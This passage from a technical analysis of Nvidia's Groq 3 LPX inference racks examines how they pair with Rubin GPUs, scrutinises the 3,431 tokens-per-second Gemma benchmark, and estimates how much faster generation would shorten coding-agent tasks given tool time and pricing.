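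At 3.4 tokens per check, a user who gets 1,000 tokens per second needs about 300 checks and therefore 600 crossings between the racks each second. AFD with 60 full-attention layers needs 120,000. With drafting, each message contains a few token IDs, and each rack keeps its own KV cache, so both models have to process the input before drafting can start.

StorageReview expects a small draft model to fit in the SRAM of one tray or a few. Patel and colleagues put draft models at tens of gigabytes, which would require several LPX trays or the use of LPX's DRAM. A larger drafter usually matches the large model better, so more of its tokens are accepted, but it runs more slowly.

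The arrangement works well for a large model that already runs reasonably fast on GPUs and has a smaller relative that produces similar output. It works poorly on text that the small model cannot predict. It also helps less when the GPUs are serving many users, because checking four tokens takes four times as much FFN computation as processing one, and a full batch leaves no spare capacity for it. Small batches are also a problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because the four tokens may need different experts.

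Speculative decoding can also make AFD easier. If each pass through the illustrative 60-layer model yields 3.4 tokens, the pass can take 3.4 milliseconds instead of one. The time available per crossing then rises from 8 to 28 microseconds, minus drafting time. Fu and colleagues found a related benefit on GPUs. Checking several tokens together reuses the same read of the KV cache but multiplies the expert work, which AFD moves elsewhere.

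### Connecting a timetable to machines without one

All three arrangements have to pass data between LPUs, which follow a timetable, and GPUs, which do not. According to Patel and colleagues, FPGAs on the LPX trays convert the LPUs' own link protocol into Ethernet, and the data then travels through Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches to the GPUs. Each FPGA serves eight LPUs. The FPGAs also connect to one another through the rack's backplane, and Patel and colleagues believe these links help coordinate the LPUs' timing.

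The reports do not explain how the bridge fits data that arrives at unpredictable times into the compiler's schedule. The natural method would be to buffer incoming data until the next cycle the compiler has reserved for input. If those cycles came every two microseconds, a vector would wait one microsecond on average. In AFD, that wait would recur for every layer and take up part of the same 8.3 microseconds.

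The amount of work is also unpredictable. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia has to schedule dynamic workloads statically, meaning that the compiler must plan the work before its size is known. For example, suppose a layer has 256 experts, and the router sends one token from each of 32 users to eight of them. That makes 256 assignments, an average of one per expert, but a popular expert might get five. A schedule with five slots for every expert would leave four fifths of the slots empty, while one with fewer slots would sometimes make a token wait for another round. Nvidia may have a better solution, but any fixed schedule involves a trade-off between empty slots and occasional delays.

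Micro-batches address a different kind of waste. In AFD, the GPUs have nothing to do for a given token while LPX runs its FFN, and LPX has nothing to do while the GPUs compute attention. The remedy is to divide the users into groups and let the GPUs work on one group while LPX works on another. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for the number of groups, m, that keeps both sides busy:

m ≥ 2 × (1 + T_c/T_f)

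T_f is the time that attention or the FFN needs for one group (ideally the two are equal), and T_c is the time for one crossing. If attention and the FFN each take 5.6 microseconds in the illustrative model and each crossing takes 2.8, one layer takes 16.7 microseconds, exactly the budget for 1,000 tokens per second. The rule then gives three groups. With one group, each side would be idle two thirds of the time.

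The extra groups do not speed up anyone's answer, because each token still takes 16.7 microseconds per layer. Overlapping lets the operator serve three groups at that speed instead of one, which lowers the cost per user. More groups are not always better, though. On the NVL72's fast internal links, Fu and colleagues got the shortest steps with two groups, because each additional group made the GPUs repeat part of their work on smaller batches.

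Dynamo, Nvidia's software for distributing inference across many machines, sends prefill to GPUs and gives priority to machines that already hold the relevant KV cache. It also accounts for how quickly each request needs an answer, so that a coding agent does not wait behind a batch of long documents. According to Nvidia, Dynamo also coordinates the exchange between GPUs and LPUs during AFD.

Dynamo has to set up in advance whatever it does within a token. It can hardly make a fresh decision on an ordinary processor at every crossing, since there would be 120,000 crossings per second for each user. In FastAFD, Fu and colleagues made the GPUs wait for the host processor between decoding steps, which lengthened each step by 14 milliseconds and cut throughput by 32%. At 1,000 tokens per second, that delay would be fourteen times the total time available for a token.

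Programmers use the LPUs through CUDA, the platform on which most software for Nvidia's GPUs runs. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia has made the LPU a fully supported CUDA target. StorageReview describes the LPU as an accelerator within the existing CUDA software, which sends it work token by token so the application doesn't have to manage the transfer. If this works in practice, an AI company could add LPX without rewriting its serving software, which Groq could not have offered on its own. The LPU compiler must still produce a schedule for each model before it can run on the LPUs.

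### What Nvidia has measured and what it projects

Nvidia's August post gives a speed from LPX hardware only for decode. An LPX system ran Gemma 4 31B, a small dense model, at 3,431 tokens per second. Nvidia does not say which hardware did the prefill, so the figure does not show how quickly a Rubin rack can hand over a cache.

The post includes no measurements of the two racks working together, either for AFD or for drafting on LPX. The published AFD measurements used GPUs on both sides, at speeds per user that LPX is supposed to exceed many times over. Fu and colleagues also ran their speculative decoding experiments on GPUs, with simulated drafts.

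For very large models, Nvidia shows a chart of "GPT-OSS 2T" on Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX, which it labels a projection. GPT-OSS 120B is an open model from OpenAI with 128 experts per layer. The 2T version is Nvidia's enlargement of it to 2 trillion weights, about 17 times the size. Engineers can simulate such a model, or run one with meaningless weights to time it, but its speed depends on how many layers the enlarged model has, how many of them use full attention, and how many experts each token needs. In the text around the chart, Nvidia does not specify these numbers or which of the three arrangements the chart assumes.

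The weight format also affects how much rack memory a model needs. OpenAI published GPT-OSS 120B with 4-bit weights, but the LP30 cannot calculate with fewer than 8 bits. StorageReview counts 53 gigabytes for the model's FFNs and says they fit in a single LPX rack with room to spare. At 8 bits they would fill about 115 of the rack's 128 gigabytes, and the 2-trillion-weight version would need many racks.

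Nvidia's March post claimed up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of the older GB200 NVL72 for a similar case, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights, a 400,000-token input and about 400 tokens per second for each user. That speed is less demanding than the illustrative 1,000. It would allow 21 microseconds per crossing with 60 full-attention layers, and a model with mostly windowed layers would have far more time per crossing. Nothing in the mechanism rules out Nvidia's projection, but it depends on the delay between racks, the waste in the fixed schedules and how well the overlap works. Nvidia's two posts give no measurements of any of these.

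## What the Artificial Analysis speed test measured

On August 21, 2026, three days before Nvidia's announcement, Artificial Analysis sent requests to a Groq 3 LPX system and timed the answers. StorageReview gives the date. Nvidia says the system was in one of its own data centers and ran Gemma 4 31B. The median speed was 3,431 output tokens per second with 100,000-token inputs and 3,382 with 10,000-token inputs.

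Nvidia (2026) rounds the higher figure down to 3,400 in its press release. The caption of StorageReview's chart gives 3,401, which may be a typo for 3,431. These differences are under 1%, too small to matter.

### How Artificial Analysis timed the answers

Artificial Analysis mostly tests public, pay-per-token services, but it tested LPX on a private, pre-release service. Tom's Hardware reports that it sent 50 requests, each after the last had finished, and took the median. The machine therefore never had more than one answer to generate at a time. This is the high-interactivity, low-throughput end of the tradeoff, where LPX should perform best.

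Fifty answers of 5,000 tokens each would take 73 seconds to generate at the measured speed, so the timed part of the test may have been very short. The test shows how fast the machine can generate tokens but not how it performs over days of service.

Artificial Analysis has changed its method since August. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* lists the revisions, the latest dated November 3, 2026. Before that date, output speed excluded the time to first token, which is the wait while the system processes the input. Now it is measured from when the request is sent until the last token arrives. The LPX figure uses the old method, so it covers decode but not prefill.

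With an input of 100,000 tokens, that matters a good deal. Suppose the answer is 5,000 tokens long, and compare LPX with a rival that decodes at 870 tokens per second, the speed of the next-fastest service in the August comparison. The waits in this table are invented, and both systems get the same one:

| Wait for the first token | LPX, whole request | Rival, whole request | LPX's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
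| Not counted (the old rule) | 3,431/s | 870/s | 3.9 times |
| 1 second | 2,035/s | 741/s | 2.7 times |
| 3 seconds | 1,122/s | 572/s | 2.0 times |

Nvidia's August post does not include the time to first token on LPX. A buyer who cares about total response time would need that number as much as the one Nvidia advertises.

The other revision that affects the LPX result concerns how tokens are counted. In August, Artificial Analysis used OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer to count tokens for every model it tested. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a common tokenizer makes their speeds comparable. The choice of tokenizer does not affect comparisons between services that all run Gemma. But Gemma has its own tokenizer, so 3,431 tokens per second is not exactly the rate at which it produced tokens. If Gemma used 110 of its own tokens for every 100 that Artificial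 Analysis counted, it generated about 3,770 per second.

Tom's Hardware writes that Google Cloud served the private endpoint, which conflicts with Nvidia's account. Artificial Analysis runs its test program on Google Cloud, so Tom's Hardware may have confused the computer that sent the requests with the one that answered them. The distance between the two computers delays the first token but has little effect on the result, because one generates each token without waiting for the previous one to reach the other.

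### Ten times the input at the same speed

The median speed was 1.4% higher with the longer input. A longer input should lower the speed of a machine that spends most of its time reading memory. With an 8-bit cache, the longer input adds 3.7 gigabytes to the data Gemma reads for each token, enough to slow a single Rubin GPU by about a tenth.

The longer input did not slow LPX down, because reading the cache takes up very little of its time. Even 72 chips, the fewest that can hold the weights and one such cache, can read the extra 3.7 gigabytes in about a third of a microsecond, while each token takes 291 microseconds. A longer cache cannot make decoding faster, so the slightly higher speed on the longer input probably comes from differences in the text or from chance.

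Nvidia expects LPX to keep this speed with inputs of several hundred thousand tokens. That is plausible for Gemma, whose cache would take up about 17 gigabytes at 400,000 tokens. The cache would fit in the rack beside the weights, and reading it would take a few microseconds at most. The flat result is much weaker evidence about other models, because only ten of Gemma's 60 layers cache the whole text. Llama 3 70B, with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, would run out of room in a single rack somewhere below 200,000 tokens.

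At the time of the test, Artificial Analysis showed speeds for the 10,000-token workload by default on its site, but Nvidia advertised the 100,000-token result. The medians were so close that this choice made no difference to LPX's own number, but it may have affected the size of LPX's lead, since a rival could well lose more speed on long inputs.

### The fourfold lead

Nvidia's "4x" is rounded from 3.9, the ratio of 3,431 to 870. Tom's Hardware reports that 870 is the speed of the fastest public service for the model at that input length. Nvidia did not name the company behind it. ServeTheHome thinks the rival is a Cerebras CS-3, a computer built around Cerebras's wafer-sized chip. This is plausible because Cerebras also keeps weights in SRAM and markets its speed, but ServeTheHome inferred it from a chart and it has not been confirmed.

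Unlike LPX in this test, the public services share their hardware among paying customers, so they may have run the request from Artificial Analysis in a batch with other people's. In the earlier example of a Rubin GPU running Gemma, having eight users instead of one nearly halves the maximum speed for each. An SRAM machine would lose speed at a different rate, and nobody outside these companies knows how busy their machines were. Some of the factor of four comes from hardware and some may come from LPX having no other customers to serve, but the two can't be separated using the published numbers.

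The LPX setup would also have broken Artificial Analysis's rules for public services. Artificial Analysis forbids companies on its leaderboards to send its requests to reserved hardware or process them in smaller batches than other customers' requests, so that listed speeds match what an ordinary developer gets. These rules did not apply to Nvidia, which was not offering a public service, but the comparison is still between a machine with a single user and products on sale.

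The comparison would be fairer if Cerebras offered a private endpoint with no other users, or if Artificial Analysis tested Nebius's LPX service once it opens to customers. The second option would be more useful to a developer choosing between services, because Nebius will have to decide how many users share each rack. It may well give each user less than 3,431 tokens per second to serve more people.

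Comparing the hardware itself would also require knowing how much of it each side used. Gemma's 31 gigabytes of 8-bit weights would fit on one Cerebras wafer, which has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, while 16-bit weights would need two. With 8-bit weights and everything in SRAM, Nvidia could have used anywhere from 72 chips to the full 256. In its post, Nvidia describes the hardware only as an LPX "system".

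The test also leaves out any machine that has no public Gemma service. If a laboratory ran the model for a single user on a private rack of GPUs tuned for speed, its result would not appear on the chart. Nvidia's phrase "nearest alternative platform" therefore means the fastest other service that Artificial Analysis had measured, which may be slower than the fastest that anyone could build.

Nvidia accurately ties the factor of four to the 100,000-token test in its blog post. In its press release, it more loosely promises "4x faster responsiveness for agents", in the same sentence as its claim about coding in minutes instead of hours. An agent's responsiveness also depends on prefill and the tools it runs, neither of which the test timed.

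### Coding speed without coding tasks

Artificial Analysis sent each service requests containing a long input and a task, and timed the single answer the model wrote to each. The model did not open files, run tests or fix bugs, so the test did not involve an agent, although the release presents the result as evidence of speed in "agentic coding". Artificial Analysis did not need to assess the quality of the answers because every service was running the same model.

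On November 3, more than two months after the LPX test, Artificial Analysis added agentic sessions with several turns and tool calls. For these sessions, it divides the number of output tokens by the time the service takes to answer, excluding the time the tools take to run. Testing LPX this way would show more than a single request can, including how quickly the system handles each new piece of context, but it would not measure how much sooner a developer gets working code.

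Nvidia's own staff also timed the same model on coding questions from SPEED-Bench, an open-source benchmark. Nvidia reports a median of 4,767 tokens per second and an 80th percentile of 5,520, meaning a fifth of the answers were faster than 5,520. These figures are 39% and 61% above the Artificial Analysis median. Nvidia does not report how many answers were correct.

### Speculative decoding and precision

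Nvidia does not say whether LPX used speculative decoding in either test, but the spread of its results suggests that it did. Every operation on LPX follows a fixed timetable, so a pass through the model should take the same time whether Gemma is writing a Python function or a summary of a novel. If each pass produced exactly one token, the speed would barely depend on the text. Speculative decoding is faster on predictable text because the model accepts more of the drafted tokens. Artificial Analysis gives this as its reason for using varied prompts.

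Code contains many predictable tokens, which can raise the share of a drafter's proposals that the main model accepts. If a drafter proposes four tokens at a time, the formula for expected tokens per check gives 2.3 when the main model accepts each token with a probability of 60%, and 3.2 when the probability is about 78%. That difference alone would raise the speed by 39%, the same as the gap between the two medians. These acceptance rates were chosen to match that gap, but both are ordinary.

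Different token counting may explain part of the 39% difference. Nvidia says that Artificial Analysis used the common tokenizer but doesn't say which one Nvidia used. If Nvidia counted Gemma's own tokens, the same text could have produced a higher number, though probably not 39% higher. Nvidia may also have timed the answers inside its own network or used more chips. Question length is an unlikely cause, even if the SPEED-Bench questions were much shorter than 100,000 tokens, because the two Artificial Analysis results show that length hardly matters here. Speculative decoding remains the most likely cause, though only Nvidia can confirm it.

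If LPX did use the technique, the result is still valid, since the answers are just as good and rivals can use it too. But the speed would then depend on what users ask for, and someone whose prompts produce unpredictable text should expect slower output than the median.

The precision of the weights is also unclear. Nvidia writes that its own tests and those by Artificial Analysis confirmed "no loss of precision or model quality". Read strictly, this would mean LPX ran the 16-bit weights, but it could also mean that Nvidia stored them in 8 bits and the answers were just as good.

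Both versions would fit in the rack's SRAM. At 16 bits, the weights take up 62 gigabytes, about half of the SRAM, and Gemma's cache for one long conversation adds at most 9. The measured speed doesn't show which version ran either. Reading 62 gigabytes with all 256 chips takes 1.6 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes about one more microsecond at the LP30's probable 16-bit speed. Both times are too short to notice in a measurement of 291 microseconds.

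Artificial Analysis lists such choices as a known limitation of its speed tests and says it is moving toward disclosing them fully. It has a separate index that compares the accuracy of the same open model across the companies that serve it. A score for LPX on that index would be better evidence of quality than a statement in Nvidia's post.

### Where 291 microseconds go

Very little of the time LPX spends on each token goes to the memory traffic that limits a GPU.

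If only 64 of the rack's chips were at work and the weights were stored at 8 bits each, the chips could read the 31 gigabytes of weights in 3.2 microseconds, at the 150 terabytes per second that Nvidia lists for each LPU. Assuming 64 chips is cautious because that many can barely hold the weights, with no room for a cache of 100,000 tokens, and more chips would read the weights faster.

The chips also have to load the weights into their multipliers, which probably takes longer than reading them from memory. If the LP30 fills its four grids in 20 cycles, as Groq's first chip did, it loads 20,480 weights per cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz, 64 chips would then need 16 microseconds to load the whole model. The chips read and load weights at the same time, so the total is less than the sum of the two times.

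The remaining delay to estimate comes from exchanges between chips. Nvidia's August post doesn't give the chip-to-chip latency, but Tom's Hardware lists it as 350 nanoseconds in its account of the Hot Chips talk. With 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, each pass has 120 exchanges. The delays add up to 42 microseconds if data goes straight from one chip to another, or 126 microseconds if each exchange takes three hops in a row, which is plausible when dozens of chips have to combine their results.

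| Part of the work, with 64 chips | Time per pass | Share of 291 µs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights at full SRAM speed | 3 µs | 1% |
| Loading them into the multipliers | 16 µs | 5% |
| 120 exchanges of one hop each | 42 µs | 14% |
| 120 exchanges of three hops each | 126 µs | 43% |

Even with three hops, about half of the time is unexplained. Part of it must go to the small sequential steps inside each layer, such as those of attention, and to moving data across the chip between them. Picking a token at the end of each pass also takes time, as does running a draft model, if there is one. Nvidia has not published a breakdown, so we can only guess how much time each of these takes.

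Speculative decoding would further reduce the share of each pass spent loading weights from memory. If each pass yielded 2.3 tokens, it would last 670 microseconds instead of 291, and loading the weights would take about 2% of that time.

LPX has largely removed the bottleneck it targets, at least for a model of this size, leaving a long series of short delays. In the example without drafts, doubling the speed of the memory and of loading the multipliers would save 8 microseconds per token and raise the speed from 3,431 to about 3,530 tokens per second. Halving the delay between chips would save 63 microseconds in the three-hop case and raise the speed to almost 4,400. Chen's tests of the H100 showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

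More chips would therefore do little for a single user. Going from 64 to 256 would cut the loading time from 16 to 4 microseconds, but the data might need more hops. A model with fewer layers would gain more because it has fewer exchanges, and so would a model whose text a drafter can predict well.

### The rack that decodes 11,000 tokens per second

A few days after the test, Nvidia showed the same model running much faster in an onstage demonstration at Hot Chips, reaching 10,996 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware. Igor Arsovski, the former Groq architect who gave the talk, called this figure "self-reported" and told the audience that Nvidia was aiming for independent benchmarks they could trust.

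ServeTheHome describes the figure as what a single rack can decode, but doesn't give the number of users or the input length. The figure could be throughput, the total for everyone the rack is serving. It would then be enough for about 3.2 users at the tested speed. This fits the time budget well, because chips that spend most of their time waiting on one user's token could work on another's.

But 11,000 tokens per second would be surprisingly low as a total. With 8-bit weights, the rack has room for 21 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. If none of them slowed the others down, they would produce 72,000 tokens per second in total. Three Rubin GPUs, each serving as many users as in the earlier example, could in principle match the whole rack's output, though each user would get a small fraction of the speed. Nvidia may not have been trying to fill the rack, in which case 11,000 isn't the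 rack's maximum.

The other reading is that one user received all 11,000 tokens per second, or one every 91 microseconds. That would be very tight without drafts, since the exchanges alone take at least 42 microseconds. It becomes possible with a drafter and very predictable text, and a company choosing a stage demonstration would naturally pick a prompt that runs fast. The SPEED-Bench results show how much the text can affect speed. Neither reading is certain enough to use for calculating how many customers a rack could serve.

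Nvidia's later tests of decision models on LPX measure the time to a short verdict rather than the speed at which a long answer streams. The company's index of technical posts also lists a November 16, 2026 post on MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark in the MLPerf family. In the post's title, Nvidia claims the lead for Vera Rubin NVL72 and does not mention LPX.

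## Why coding agents want faster generation, and how much it helps them

A coding agent works in a loop of model calls and tool calls. To fix the leap-year bug, the model might search the project for "leap", open a file, edit it and run the tests. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer to the developer instead of another instruction to a tool.

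Each step depends on the one before, because the model can't edit a file it hasn't seen. The delays therefore add up, and 200 waits of five seconds take almost 17 minutes. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of systems that serve coding agents, recommends measuring the time to complete a whole session, since the usual metrics cover only the delays within one model call.

### How long the loops are

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover 4,265 sessions, about 357,000 model calls and 433,000 tool calls. In a session, the developer makes one or more requests, and each request sets off a series of steps. A step is one model call plus any tools it uses.

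| | Median | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up steps per request | 1 | 7.8 | 20 | 86 |
| Follow-up steps per session | 15 | 74 | 135 | 1,107 |
| Cached context per step (Claude) | 126,000 tokens | 194,000 | 467,000 | 918,000 |
| Output per step (Claude) | 252 tokens | 690 | 1,671 | 6,571 |

A follow-up step is one that starts from a tool's result instead of a message from the developer. The median session has about 16 steps in total. Sessions with the "hundreds or thousands of inference steps" that Nvidia mentions in its press release do exist, but they are rare.

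Each step adds the model's output and the tool's result to the context. In TraceLab, this is typically 1,700 to 1,800 tokens, so 200 steps would add around 350,000. When the context approaches the model's limit, the software replaces most of it with a summary. This happened at least once in about a tenth of the sessions.

Long contexts slowed generation in these logs. Codex's median decoding speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of context to 55 with 185,000. In the Gemma test, LPX was as fast with 100,000 tokens of context as with 10,000, so it would avoid this slowdown, at least for models with caches as compact as Gemma's.

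### Nvidia's example and the time for a whole task

In its technical post, Nvidia imagines an agent that has read hundreds of files and now writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code. Generating those tokens takes about 1.5 seconds on LPX, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. At 60 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia gives for popular tools, it would take 83 seconds.

The amount is realistic. The TraceLab logs contain 187 million output tokens and about 39,000 requests, or 4,800 tokens per request. But the model writes those tokens in about nine separate calls, with tools running in between. The time for a task is roughly:

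steps × (tokens per step ÷ speed + tool time per step)

Suppose a task takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each:

| Output speed | Total with 5 seconds of tools per step | Total with half a second of tools per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens/s | 2,667 s | 1,767 s |
| 100 tokens/s | 2,000 s | 1,100 s |
| 870 tokens/s | 1,115 s | 215 s |
| 3,400 tokens/s | 1,029 s | 129 s |

Going from 100 to 3,400 tokens per second makes generation 34 times faster. The whole task becomes 8.5 times faster with the fast tools, but only 1.9 times faster with the slow tools, because their 1,000 seconds of tool time don't change. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

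The returns also diminish quickly. The next-fastest Gemma service in the August speed test ran at 870 tokens per second, and replacing it with LPX would shorten the slow-tool task by 8% and the fast-tool task by 40%. Both gains are far smaller than the fourfold gain in Nvidia's press release.

Nvidia also says in the release that LPX enables "coding in minutes versus hours", but it doesn't specify the task or the slower system. Speeding up generation from 100 to 3,400 tokens per second would cut a two-hour task to ten minutes only if decoding took up at least 94% of the two hours. A task that takes two hours on the service running at 870 tokens per second would still take about half an hour on LPX, even if it used no tools.

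### How real agents divide their time

Zhu and colleagues attribute 41.0% of the total response time in the TraceLab logs to generation and 59.8% to tools (the shares add up to slightly more than 100%), so decoding took up far less than 94%. The average request took 4.3 minutes. If generation took no time, these requests would finish about 1.7 times as fast overall.

Even that limit overstates how much LPX could help, because generation time in the logs includes the wait for the first token, which faster decoding doesn't shorten. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate this wait at 3.1 seconds per step and the median decoding speed at 61 tokens per second. The average Codex step has 415 output tokens, which take 6.8 seconds at that speed, so the wait is nearly a third of the step's generation time. If the same proportion holds for Claude, the limit drops from 1.7 to about 1.4.

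The median request took 38 seconds, with medians of 29 seconds for generation and 0.3 seconds for tools. These medians differ so much from the averages because tool calls of more than a minute made up only 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. A faster model would noticeably shorten most requests, but the long builds and experiments that account for most of the hours would take as long as before.

Faster generation would also shorten some of the time logged as tool use, because an agent can start a subagent to handle part of the job, and the subagent's model calls are counted as tool time. Other tool time is spent waiting for a person, as when Claude Code uses a tool to ask the developer a question. In Codex, about 19% of measured tool time fell outside the tool's own execution, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that part of this was spent waiting for permission to run commands.

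*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports a split of running time between model and tools under which faster generation would help much more. The study ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with two open models, including Gemma 4 31B, the model in Nvidia's speed record. On a server with two H100 GPUs, the model took 71 to 98% of the running time and tools took the rest. Decode took at least 91% of the model's time, because the server kept the KV cache between steps and had little new text to prefill.

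On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, tools took at most 17.7% of the time. In the worst case, where prefill's share is also at its highest, decode takes about 75% of the time, so faster decoding could speed up these tasks by at most about four times. On a benchmark of data analysis tasks, where tools took only 2 to 4% of the time, the limit would be at least eight times.

The two studies' results differ mainly because the agents were doing different work. Yuan and colleagues gave agents self-contained benchmark tasks on a fairly slow server, with no developer to approve commands. The TraceLab developers were building and evaluating research systems, and some of their commands ran for hours. A company whose tests finish in a second should expect results closer to Yuan's, and one with a 20-minute build should expect results closer to TraceLab's. Cutting a coding task from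 hours to ten minutes would be exceptional at either company.

### What customers pay for speed

AI companies have nevertheless found people willing to pay for faster output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (February 2026) announced a coding model that ran on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Subscribers to the expensive ChatGPT Pro plan could try it but had to accept a smaller model in exchange for the speed.

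In August, OpenAI offered similar speed with GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that ran the model on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on Cerebras's blog, that this is five times the speed of the fast mode of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Only selected customers had access at first. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, one of those customers, said the speed let developers work alongside the model in a more focused way.

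The next version of Ultrafast ran on ordinary GPUs. In October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, were generating tokens up to eight times faster than in the model's standard mode. For Nvidia, this is evidence of demand for speed, but also that GPUs can meet some of that demand without LPX. OpenAI, a reported buyer of LPX, widened access to Ultrafast when it launched GPT-6.2 in November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026).

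Prices have risen faster than speed in some of these services and more slowly in others:

| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 fast mode | 2.5 times, later about 1.75 | 6 times |
| OpenAI, fast mode in Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI, Fast mode for developers with GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
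| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 8 times | 6 times |

The Anthropic figures come from Xie and colleagues. The others come from OpenAI's developer documentation, including *Speed*, *Fast mode* and the price list, *Flagship models*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate, or $120 per million output tokens, until the end of February 2027, then rises to six times the standard rate. The lower price looks like an introductory offer, so demand this winter may overstate how willing customers will be to pay the higher price.

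Figures on how much people use these services are scarce. Xie and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 fast mode accounted for 80% of their firm's AI spending in April 2026, when that spending peaked at $10 million a year. Because fast tokens cost six times as much, 80% of the money would buy only 40% of the tokens if the rest went to the same model at the standard price. Many of the firm's engineers also refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7, which had no fast mode. This shows a strong preference at only one firm, and its analysts later considered fast mode a worse deal once its speed fell from over 100 tokens per second to about 70.

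Cerebras's two subscription plans for coding agents, at $50 and $200 a month, were sold out as of October 2, according to Morph's *Cerebras Pricing* (2026). This is another sign of demand, but it's hard to say how strong a sign without knowing how many subscriptions Cerebras had to sell.

### When slower generation is good enough

Many agents work while nobody is waiting. *Codex CLI Service Tiers Explained* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends OpenAI's slow, cheap tier for jobs such as writing test suites overnight or documenting many files. OpenAI is phasing out that tier, but it takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price for background requests that can wait up to eight hours. Ultrafast currently costs five times as much as that, rising to ten times in March.

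Ultrafast multiplies the price of all tokens, even those it doesn't speed up, such as cached input. In TraceLab, rereading cached context made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, and output only 11.2%. (GPT-6.2 has cheaper caching than the models in that study, so the imbalance is probably smaller now.) The average request cost $1.01 and, by the estimate above, involved about 70 seconds of decoding. A service with eight times the speed at three times the price would save about a minute and cost $2 more, or around $120 per hour saved. At six times the price, it would be about $300 per hour saved. That can be well worth paying during an outage at a bank, but it is expensive for a routine bug fix.

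Running several slow agents in parallel is a common alternative to faster generation. A developer with five unrelated bugs can give one to each of five agents, and the waits overlap. Running agents in parallel doesn't help with a single long chain of steps, and the developer has to keep track of five pieces of work. It can also overload the server. When Yuan and colleagues went from 15 agents to 20 on one server, the conversations no longer fit in GPU memory. The share of input the server could reuse from its cache fell from 99% to 17%, and each request slowed from 30 to 17 tokens per second.

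In TraceLab, pauses before the developer's next message made up 92.3% of session time, though this includes sessions left open overnight. With each pause capped at an hour, pauses still account for 64.3% of the time, tools for 21.2% and generation for 14.5%. Eliminating generation time would shorten such a session by about a seventh. The real effect could be larger, because a developer may stay at the screen for a two-second answer but will do something else during a four-minute wait. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about "flow state", but neither they nor Zhu and colleagues measured the effect.

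Software improvements can also reduce waiting without new hardware. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and a model that needs half the tokens finishes writing in half the time. The service used to reach the model matters too. WorkOS, a software company, found that whole agent runs took 1,544 seconds through OpenAI's general developer interface and 2,230 seconds through Codex, or 1.44 times as long. That test included only four runs through each service, and all the errors occurred in the Codex runs. Still, the difference is about as large as the speedup that near-instant decoding could give, based on the TraceLab averages.

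### More reasoning in the same time

All these calculations assume that an agent does the same work at any speed. Nvidia argues in its press release that faster generation leaves more time to inspect files, test code and verify results without making the user wait longer. If so, the agent's work would improve, but measurements of completion time would not show it.

In the example with five seconds of tools per step, an agent generating 100 tokens per second spends another five seconds writing 500 tokens. At 3,400 tokens per second, it could write 17,000 tokens in those five seconds. If it still wrote only 500 tokens per step, it could complete about 390 steps in the time that 200 took before. Faster generation therefore allows up to 34 times as much reasoning but less than twice as many tool-based checks, and running a test often gives the agent more information than further reasoning does.

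There is some evidence that reasoning saves at least as much work as it adds. Yuan and colleagues ran Gemma and Qwen with reasoning on and off. On a set of database tasks, Gemma needed an average of 18 turns with reasoning and 109 without. Much of the difference came from repeated failures to edit files. Without reasoning, Gemma attempted 2,757 edits, 95% of which failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. Faster generation alone would have finished that run sooner but would not have reduced the number of turns. Reasoning made a smaller difference for Qwen. The experiment compared some reasoning with none, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent that already reasons would benefit from 34 times as much.

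Cost and context length would also limit that much reasoning. Using 17,000 tokens in each of 200 steps comes to 3.4 million tokens, which would cost $408 at GPT-6.2 Astra's current Ultrafast price, compared with $4 for the original 100,000 tokens at the standard rate. The reasoning would also fill a million-token context after about 60 steps, since agents of this kind usually keep it there until the request is complete, as Yuan and colleagues explain.

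OpenAI makes a more modest argument from its own research. Its staff commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into a working day, so they would be waiting for results that they now leave to run overnight. It gives no timings, and the gain depends on how much of the night is spent on the model writing rather than on the experiments running.

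## Power, cost and rival fast-inference systems

Nvidia's main economic argument for LPX, made in March, is that LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 together could produce up to 35 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, a rack from Nvidia's previous generation. The figure applies to one case, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights, a 400,000-token input and about 400 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia labels it "projected performance" on its product page.

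### Why the ratio comes out at 35

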